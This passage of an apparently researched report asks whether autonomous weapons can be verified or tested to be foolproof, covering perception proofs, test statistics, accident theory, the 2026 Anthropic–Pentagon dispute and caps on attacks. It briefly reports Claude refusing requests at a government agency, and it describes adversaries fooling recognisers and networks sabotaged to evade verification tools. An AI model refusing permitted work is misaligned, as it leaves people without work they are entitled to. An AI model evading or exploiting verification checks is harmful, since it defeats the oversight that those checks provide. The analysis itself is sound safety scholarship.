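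So someone also has to show that the real errors stay within the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), researchers check this only against data because real perception systems are so complex.

Miao and colleagues also used the idea to correct errors during a journey. Their method takes the camera's estimate, works out which true positions could have produced it, and acts as if the most dangerous one were real. They tried it on 45 simulations, in various kinds of weather, in which a car with cruise control had broken a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. The researchers think the other 12 failed because their model of the possible positions, another neural network, did not fully match the real perception system.

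Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on perception contracts had not studied what happens when visual conditions change. They propose a guarantee in two parts. Engineers first model the perception errors using data from a familiar environment, and a tool calculates that the vehicle stays safe with, say, at least 95 per cent probability. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the model still applies there, which might be 90 per cent on a cloudy day and 10 per cent in fog. The guarantee gets weaker as conditions become less familiar, but users can see this from the second probability.

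The US Air Force's munitions researchers helped pay for this work, but the tests so far involve only two simple simulated tasks, including one in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The method also requires data from the new environment in advance, which an army may not have when it sends a drone over enemy territory.

### Assumptions about the world

Proofs about a moving vehicle also depend on assumptions about the world. Fulton and colleagues argue that all three assumptions behind the stop-sign proof fail in real autonomous systems.

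| Assumption | In the stop-sign proof | How it could fail for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows where all relevant objects are, at least to within some error | The car knows the sign's position | A new building is missing from the drone's map |
| The designer knows every action that the vehicle, and everyone else, might take | Nothing else moves | A civilian runs towards the target after the drone has chosen it |
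| The model of motion is accurate | The car can always brake at full strength | Wind or damage makes the drone slower to stop |

A controller with a correct safety proof can still let a drone leave its permitted area if the proof relies on a wrong model of the drone's motion. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop, so a controller that brakes 40 metres from the edge of the area is provably safe. If a damaged motor halves the braking, the drone needs 80 metres and crosses the edge at about 14 metres per second.

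Researchers have made some progress in removing the assumption that the system knows where everything is. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method for verifying controllers that take only images as input. The method splits a scene into separate objects, calculates how each object's pixels can change as it moves, and recombines the objects into an image. The examples are standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a trained network replaces the camera in the proof, as in the taxiway example. Both methods need a scene that someone has already modelled, so they do not help when a building is missing from the map.

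Imperfect models are still useful. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a field test of a robot that revealed 33 bugs. Researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation, though they already knew what to look for.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), by a working group of engineers from universities, industry and government, traces other gaps to uncertainty and context. Uncertainty includes "unknown unknowns", which nobody can put in a model because nobody has thought of them. Context includes the legal and social expectations that apply in a given situation. People expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but "reasonable" is very hard to turn into a list of requirements.

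Showing that a car meets even a simple requirement, such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", involves several kinds of proof. One covers how the sensors register a pedestrian, another how the software decides to stop, and a third how the brakes respond. These proofs use different concepts, so together they do not automatically prove that the whole car meets the requirement.

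Leahy and colleagues also want systems to detect when their model no longer matches reality, and to have verified fallback behaviour for those cases. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. The work by Miao and by Peper makes a start on detecting and correcting perception errors, but only in simulation, and neither method would help a vehicle in a situation nobody had foreseen.

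### Opponents who look for the exceptions

If a network misreads one picture in a million and pictures arrive at random, the error may hardly matter, but an opponent who knows which picture the network misreads could try to paint it on every truck. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, includes adversaries among the features of open environments that make verification harder.

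Verification tools can help such an opponent because they also find counterexamples, as α,β-CROWN did for most of the traffic-sign claims. The opponent would need a copy of the weapon's network, which is plausible given what specialists recovered from the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. It would still be difficult to turn a counterexample made of pixels into a paint pattern that works from many angles and distances.

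A proof protects against every attack within the range it covers. If no small change to a picture can alter its label, no opponent can find one that does. Opponents will try something outside that range instead, such as smoke, netting or a false navigation signal. They can also build a wooden decoy tank without knowing anything about the network. A drone that attacks the decoy still meets its specification if that specification is to attack whatever looks like a tank.

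### Updates and learning in service

A proof about a network applies to one exact set of numbers. In the earlier example with two units, y = h1 + h2 is never more than 2. If retraining changes the formula to y = h1 + 1.01 × h2, y reaches 2.02 when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so the proven limit no longer holds.

For a small steering network, this is a minor nuisance, because engineers can rerun the tool in seconds or minutes. It is a bigger problem when the evidence consists of tests. Fulton and colleagues note that even a slight modification should then require complete recertification. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original.

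When a weapon learns after launch, nobody is there to run the tool. Leahy and colleagues would like the weapon to work out how far its changes have weakened the original verification, and to warn its users. More ambitiously, it might run new tests on itself and update its verification, but then someone would have to verify the software that does this.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by freezing the network before launch. But a frozen network can become outdated if the enemy introduces a new vehicle or new camouflage. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is "not once and for all", because a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for.

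### The computer and the other drones

Most verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer in a weapon rounds its results, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and some vary the order from one run to the next. Even a tool that makes no rounding errors itself can therefore prove something that isn't true of the network running in the weapon.

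In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sabotaged networks for recognising handwritten digits. The same network could label 98 per cent of the digits correctly on one computer set-up and only 0.1 per cent on another. Every verification tool they tested failed to detect some of the sabotage.

The researchers designed these networks to fail, so an honest network would normally vary much less. A weapon's makers can also choose its hardware. Szász and colleagues say proofs could hold in practice if the computer always performs the same steps in the same order and the verification tool accounts for every detail. Another option is to verify the code that actually runs, including its rounding, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools for verifying code do not yet work well for large networks.

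A proof about a single weapon can also leave out how it interacts with others. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar patrol and both follow the rule "fire only when fired upon", a few warning shots could start a battle without either breaking the rule.

Engineers can try to model all the units together, but the model grows with each one. Position and velocity in three dimensions take six variables per drone, so a group of six drones would need 36, well beyond the 10 to 15 equations of a typical vehicle model.

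### Is verification impossible in principle?

Some critics argue that it is mathematically impossible to verify a machine's conduct. They usually start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly for every program. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. So even with a precise definition of "civilian", no method can correctly determine for every program whether it ever orders an attack on one.

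*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) treats the halting problem as evidence of a fundamental limitation in all computational systems, including artificial agents. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) give a more detailed argument in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where an untrustworthy engineer delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must read the code and decide whether the software would ever send a trolley towards workers on the track. The researchers prove that no robot can always decide correctly, even if the engineer promises that the software always finishes quickly. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of passing convoys and must attack only those with malicious code.

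The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible. Every checking method fails on some program, but any particular program might still be checkable by some method. A developer also doesn't need to check all possible programs, and can reject a controller that nobody can prove safe and build a simpler one. The drones in the thought experiment don't have this option, because they must judge whatever software their enemies have written.

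The theorems don't apply to a question about a single pass through a frozen network of ReLU units. The network performs a fixed number of steps and stops, so a tool can in principle settle any exact claim about its output by checking every combination of "on" and "off" units, though this may take far too long in practice. Questions about a controller that runs in a loop for an unlimited time can be undecidable, but proofs about particular systems are still possible, such as the Lyapunov proof for the vehicle that halves its error at each step.

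Englert and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that methods can give correct answers for some programs, and they recommend requiring makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. They would prefer that nobody developed autonomous weapons. They also worry that a government might misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable exception.

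### The case for partial proof

Few verification researchers claim they can prove everything about an autonomous system. Luckcuck recommends using readable rules for high-level decisions, where proof is practical, and keeping neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects. Engineers should then design the rest of the system so that a network's mistakes don't spread. Fulton and colleagues add that a system's safety rules should have explicit assumptions, which the system keeps checking in operation. The drone with the damaged motor could compare its actual braking with the model's prediction and start braking earlier.

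Fulton and colleagues tested parts of this approach on the Atari video game *Road Runner*. Their software found dangerous objects in each frame by matching it against stored images, and a safety rule blocked moves that would bring the player into contact with them. In another version, the system learned the effects of its own moves and produced better safety rules than those based on assumptions made in advance. The researchers call these experiments exploratory and did not show how to make the image matching reliable.

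With this approach, engineers could prove that a weapon's software never orders an attack outside a set area, after a set time, beyond a set number of shots, or when its recogniser reports less than 95 per cent confidence. These proofs rely on assumptions, some of which instruments can check. If an enemy sends false satellite signals, for example, a second, independent measurement of position may reveal the discrepancy.

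It is much harder to check in operation whether the recogniser is right. Miao and colleagues point out that a system at run time has only its own estimate, not the truth. A monitor can warn that a picture looks unlike the training data, but it has no correct answer to compare with the label "combatant". If engineers had a reliable way to obtain that answer, they could build it into the weapon's targeting.

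When a check fails, a weapon has one advantage over a car because it can usually hold its fire. But holding fire can still cause harm. A drone that calls off its attack still has to come down somewhere with its explosives, and an air defence gun that stops firing may let a missile through.

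## How reliable a weapon would have to be to count as foolproof

Engineers cannot prove that a target-recognition system trained by machine learning picks out only lawful targets, so much of the evidence about an autonomous weapon has to come from tests. Tests can show that failures are rare, but whether that makes a weapon "foolproof" depends on which of four standards people mean: it never fails, it fails less often than a stated rate, it makes no more mistakes than a trained soldier, or it is good enough for one specified use.

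### The four standards

Taken literally, a foolproof weapon is one that never fails. Verification engineers work to this standard inside their models, where a proof covers every case, but few people defend it as a test for whole weapons. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that no technology is fail-safe. The best argument for the standard is that some accidents are unacceptable however rarely they happen, such as a mistaken attack that starts a war between nuclear powers. Yet even for nuclear weapons, US requirements since 1968 have allowed a chance of accidental nuclear detonation of up to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

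Civil aviation regulators require that failures that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once per billion hours of flight. A similar limit for autonomous weapons would let engineers and critics agree in advance on what counts as a failure, and let a government weigh the expected deaths against the military benefit. The limit would need a unit, because one failure in 10,000 hours of flight is a very different level of safety from one in 10,000 encounters with civilians.

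Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later articles that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers at obeying the laws of war in the same situation. A robot feels no fear or anger, and an army can accept losing it, so it can hold its fire until it has better information. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines reported hitting civilians or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect. He doesn't claim that robots already obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. If robots ever do better than soldiers, his case is strong, because an army that still used soldiers would kill more civilians.

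This comparison is hard to make because someone would have to measure how often soldiers misidentify people in the same conditions. An average error rate also leaves out the risk that many copies of one network will make the same mistake at once. A soldier with a rifle may also be the wrong comparison. Scharre compares the autonomous weapon with a similar weapon that waits for a person to approve each target.

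The most modest standard is that a weapon be fit for a named use. Scharre thought in 2016 that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, for example against military vehicles or under the sea where there are no civilians, if they restricted the time and area enough. People judge most tools this way, and accept a circular saw as safe for a workshop even though it would be unsafe in a nursery. Under this standard, engineers can test the weapon in conditions close to the ones it will meet, but someone then has to make sure that it stays in those conditions.

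### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks with probability p each time it meets something it must not attack. The chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 per cent, testers who see no errors can rule out an error rate as high as p with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

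| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expected errors in two million encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 |

A fleet of 10,000 drones would have two million encounters with friendly or civilian objects if each drone passed just 200 people or vehicles that it must not attack. The US Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had had millions of opportunities to do so. Even if a drone passed 30,000 trials without a mistake, its failure rate could still be high enough to cause about 200 unintended engagements over two million encounters. The true rate might be far lower, but the tests couldn't show that.

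An error rate that sounds tolerable per encounter may sound worse as a share of attacks. If drones make 200 mistaken attacks in two million encounters, and also find and attack 1,000 enemy vehicles, one attack in six is a mistake.

A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the developers fix the fault by retraining the network, they strictly have to start counting again. Low rates also take a long time to test, since three million trials at one a minute would take nearly six years without a break. A simulator can run them much faster, but the failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate in real use.

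### Why an opponent spoils the sample

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the situations the weapon will meet. Flying past the same parked bus 1,000 times is closer to one trial than to 1,000. If a recogniser is reliable on dry roads but in snow mistakes one bus in 50 for a troop carrier, 30,000 clean trials in summer would not reveal the error.

Testers can account for snow by running tests somewhere cold, but an opponent's behaviour is harder to sample because the opponent chooses it after the tests are over. Suppose the network fails only in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters. Testers who sampled fairly would correctly report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if an enemy discovers the weakness and creates that situation in 1 encounter in 100, the failure rate rises a hundredfold, and the expected errors in two million encounters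 rise from 200 to 20,000.

An enemy might deliberately cause a failure to turn the weapons against their own side, or to cause civilian deaths that would embarrass the army that launched them. UNIDIR lists hacking, false signals and "behavioural hacking" among the possible causes of failure, along with changes after launch, when the surroundings or the reasons for using force there may no longer be what the operators expected. Employing people to play the enemy is a useful test, but passing it shows only that those people didn't find a weakness in the time they had.

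### Failure rates too low to test

The airliner standard comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. To stay within that rate, an aircraft with about 100 ways to fail catastrophically can have each failure happen no more than once per billion hours.

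Nobody can test software enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running day and night would still take 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for a way round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They found that predicting future reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix errors also takes impractically long. They also considered having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a million. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to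 fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together, at the very low rates required, would take as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot measure the reliability of software when the required failure rate is below about one in 10 million per hour.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood of City University in London and Lorenzo Strigini of the Italian National Research Council considered how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of doing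 so for the next 1,000.

To be confident that a system would run for a billion hours without failing, testers would have to watch it for much longer than that, or have very strong reasons for confidence before they began, such as proofs, a simple design or a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini valued such evidence but saw no sound way to derive from it a probability of failure as low as one in a billion.

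Aviation regulators judge software by how it was developed and tested, rather than by a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must link every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement, and show that their tests exercise every decision in the program. Regulators also require that no single failure can destroy the aircraft. Much of this is hard to apply to a learned recogniser, which has no line of code for "truck" to link to a requirement. Airliners also build up millions of hours of ordinary service, while a weapon may spend years in a warehouse before its first real use. Investigators examine airliner crashes in detail, and enemies rarely try to fool the aircraft.

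### What experts' estimates are worth

When tests can't establish how reliable a weapon is, officials may ask experts for an estimate instead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, compared NASA staff's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

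NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. The managers had been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, on a machine they knew well and with no enemy involved. The shuttle's flight software, famous for having few bugs, didn't cause either loss. A rubber seal failed on one shuttle, and a piece of foam insulation damaged the wing of the other.

### Are accidents inevitable?

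The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. Such technologies are both complex and "tightly coupled". Complexity means that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that one event leads straight to the next, with no slack for anyone to intervene. In his main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut because a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. Perrow thought that extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they make the system more complex.

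UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both properties, or to be part of larger systems that do. Scharre argues that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings, but that as the weapons get more complex, operators find it harder to predict when they will fail. He argues that better testing makes failures less likely, but that they are inevitable over a long enough period.

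The arithmetic supports him, since a weapon that fails on average once in 10,000 missions has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000. But anything with a failure rate above zero will probably fail eventually if it is used enough. A government deciding whether to buy a weapon needs to know how often it will fail, and Perrow's theory is more specific about why accidents happen than about how often they do.

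Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow with examples of organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, check one another's work and encourage people to report their own mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop the landings.

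The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has perhaps the best record of this sort. The Navy started it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. For every part that keeps water out or helps a flooding submarine surface, the programme requires written evidence that the part meets its specification, and auditors check this evidence. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one in the 40 years since. That one, *Scorpion*, did not have SUBSAFE certification.

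This is impressive, but the 3/n rule limits what it proves. If about 100 certified submarines were in service each year (a round number), they completed 4,000 submarine-years without a loss, which puts the upper bound on the loss rate at about 1 in 1,300 per submarine per year. SUBSAFE is also deliberately limited to flooding. It doesn't cover the risk that a crew will hit an underwater mountain, as the crew of the *San Francisco* did in 2005.

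Autonomous weapons could benefit from the same discipline before launch, but after launch the people who make a high-reliability organisation work are no longer there. A submarine's crew can notice a damp patch and deal with it, but a drone has no crew to notice that it has started to confuse buses with troop carriers. Even with people present, good habits may not be enough. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, despite the care the military took in handling them.

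### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of what is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon became part of a public fight between the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose language model Claude. Claude is not a recogniser for drones, but it can operate other software for a user. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts up to the summer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

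Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that the department had not taken up an offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. On this point, he objected to the present technology and the lack of guardrails, not to autonomous weapons as such. He didn't say what failure rate would be low enough.

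The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. The department did not reply that the technology was ready. Its complaint was about who decides, and Parnell wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in a meeting that its concerns were "understandable", but later publicly accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

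Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he was unwilling to supply a product for a use he considered unsafe. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a contract and not a hard limit, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

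Both sides have a reasonable point about who should decide. A developer is likely to know more than its customer about how its model fails. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military faces real uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

The Pentagon had its own reliability argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people could die if Claude refused a task in the middle of an operation, and pointed out that Claude had already refused requests at one government agency. Anthropic had since dealt with that problem, which involved the ordinary commercial version of the model. Anthropic was worried about the opposite failure, a weapon that attacks when it shouldn't.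 Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. If engineers raise the confidence a drone needs before it fires from 95 to 99 per cent, it will usually attack fewer civilians but let more enemy vehicles pass.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law behind that designation doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent. Neither ruling depended on whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

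The litigation was still going on in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case. The department told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

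Other suppliers' terms are less clear. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" in the deal it signed soon after the February order. But in July OpenAI published principles saying that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

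### Which standard the case for hard limits needs

Nobody can show that a weapon will never fail, and testing cannot show failure rates close to one in a billion. A serious test programme can show a rate of 1 in 10,000, as long as the weapon is used in conditions close to those of the tests. Arkin's standard, that a machine should do no worse than trained soldiers, may also be attainable. If soldiers wrongly attack in 1 encounter in 1,000, a machine needs only about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack to show that it does no worse in the same trials.

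Fitness for a named use is the easiest standard to meet, because testers know which conditions to sample. But approval means little if the weapon can leave those conditions, so this standard depends on limits of some kind. For example, if testers approve a weapon for attacking radars at sea for one hour, something has to keep it at sea and stop it when the hour is up.

The argument for hard limits only requires that, after all practical testing, a weapon could still cause more unintended deaths than a government should accept. It doesn't require "foolproof" to mean that a weapon never fails. Nobody can show that a learned controller meets that standard, but the same is true of rifles and airliners. The expected number of errors is the failure rate multiplied by the number of encounters. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a missile that encounters ten protected objects before it runs out of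 fuel has about one chance in 1,000 of attacking one of them, and it may not need much further restriction. A fleet that encounters two million would be expected to attack about 200, which is a much stronger reason for restriction.

Testing can reduce only the failure rate, and an enemy can raise it again. Limits on time and area reduce the number of encounters, and limits on shots reduce the number of attacks that can follow. Someone who agrees with Arkin might answer that soldiers would have made 300 errors where the fleet made 200. That is a good reason not to ban the fleet, but a weaker reason not to limit it, unless the limits would take away most of its military value.

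## Limiting the damage: caps on ammunition, time and area

A limit on shots, time or area restricts what a weapon can do after its software fails, but doesn't improve the software. How much harm such a limit can prevent depends on the weapon's damage potential, which Scharre breaks down into five factors.

An autonomous weapon's damage potential depends partly on the hazard of each attack. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how long a person takes to correct it, how much ammunition it carries, and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs therefore has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

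### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre illustrates this by comparing the HARM and the Harpy with two hypothetical drones that also attack radars. All four could run the same targeting software and make the same mistake, such as taking a friendly radar for an enemy one.

The HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, and it can hit the wrong radar only if one is within its narrow field of view in that time. If it hits the wrong one, the crew can stop firing HARMs.

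The Harpy can also hit only one target, because it destroys itself in the attack. But it can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long as a HARM flies, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for an enemy radar. The crew can stop launching Harpies after a bad attack, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

The two drones carry several missiles and return to base. One sends details of each radar it finds to a person, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and waits for approval before firing. The other fires without human approval. It might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles.

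| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | Long enough to search a wide area | One per approval |
| Drone that fires without asking | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Someone who fires a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands in a town, but someone who launches a Harpy can only consider whether it is acceptable to attack radars in the area generally.

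### A bound on wrong attacks

Suppose the software fails so badly that every attack is wrong. A weapon with m missiles can make at most m wrong attacks. If it makes r attacks a minute and a person needs t minutes to stop it, it can make about r × t. And if something stops it after k attacks until a person authorises more, it can make at most k. The smallest of these numbers is the bound:

wrong attacks per weapon ≤ min(m, r × t, k)

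If a drone can make three attacks a minute and a person needs five minutes to notice a failure and stop it, the drone has time for 15 attacks. If it carries eight missiles, it runs out after eight attacks. A cap of two attacks would lower that maximum to two.

The calculation gives the same bound whether the software failed because of a programming error, an enemy's false signal or an unusual snowfall. This is the main support for the third premise of the argument for hard limits, that designers can bound the harm without knowing how the controller will fail.

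A cap makes no difference if another limit is already tighter. The Harpy, for instance, can attack only once. If a supervisor could reliably stop the drone in the example within 20 seconds, the drone would make only about one wrong attack, and a cap of two would add nothing. Caps matter most for weapons that attack quickly, carry a lot of ammunition and are hard for a person to stop in time.

The cap also applies only until someone renews the weapon's permission. If the drone gets permission for two attacks four times in a row, it can fire all eight missiles, so the cap helps only if the person renewing the permission notices that something is wrong.

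The bound applies to the number of attacks, so the possible death toll also depends on how many people each attack could kill. If a single attack could kill up to ten people, a cap of two attacks reduces the worst case from 80 deaths to 20. Smaller warheads would reduce it further.

### The same flaw in 500 weapons

An army that buys 500 of these drones will probably load the same software into all of them. The drones could make up to 500 × 8 = 4,000 wrong attacks without a cap, and could still make 1,000 with a cap of two attacks each.

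It is reasonable to assume that all 500 drones would fail at once, because they may share a flaw. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is 1 in 10^1,500, which is effectively zero. But if a shared flaw makes them all fail in certain conditions, and those conditions occur on 1 in 1,000 missions, the chance that all 500 fail is 1 in 1,000. The average is half a drone failure per mission in both cases, so it does not show how likely the drones are to fail together.

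Engineers call this a common-mode failure, where one cause makes many units fail in the same way at once. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and caused a tsunami more than 12 metres high. The water came over the plant's 9-metre walls and disabled 12 of the generators. The plant could have coped with an earthquake, a flood or a power cut separately, but the earthquake caused the other two.

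Soldiers are less prone to this kind of failure than copies of a frozen network because, unlike the copies, they differ from one another. Scharre points out that one person's mistake can kill many people, but that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

The army can therefore add a fleet cap, which limits the total number of attacks all the drones can make before a person has to authorise more. A fleet cap of 20 lowers the maximum number of wrong attacks from 1,000 to 20. The cap on each drone is still useful, because without it three faulty drones could use up the whole fleet's allowance.

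A cap on the fleet's total attacks is easiest to apply if the drones can report their attacks to a shared counter. If they have no radio link, the army has to divide the allowance before launch. With 500 drones and a cap of 20 attacks, it could give ten drones two attacks each, but the other 490 couldn't attack. It could also launch the drones in small groups and wait for the results from each group before sending the next.

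Stock exchanges already use a similar limit. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. US regulators responded with measures including "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price drops too fast. Like a fleet cap, they work even if nobody knows which program is at fault. On one day in August 2015, circuit breakers stopped trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre notes, however, that nobody can call a time-out in a war, so each army would have to build such safeguards into its own weapons.

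### Three kinds of control

Caps are only one way to control an autonomous weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describe three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and where and for how long it operates. They also include mechanisms that switch the weapon off if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.
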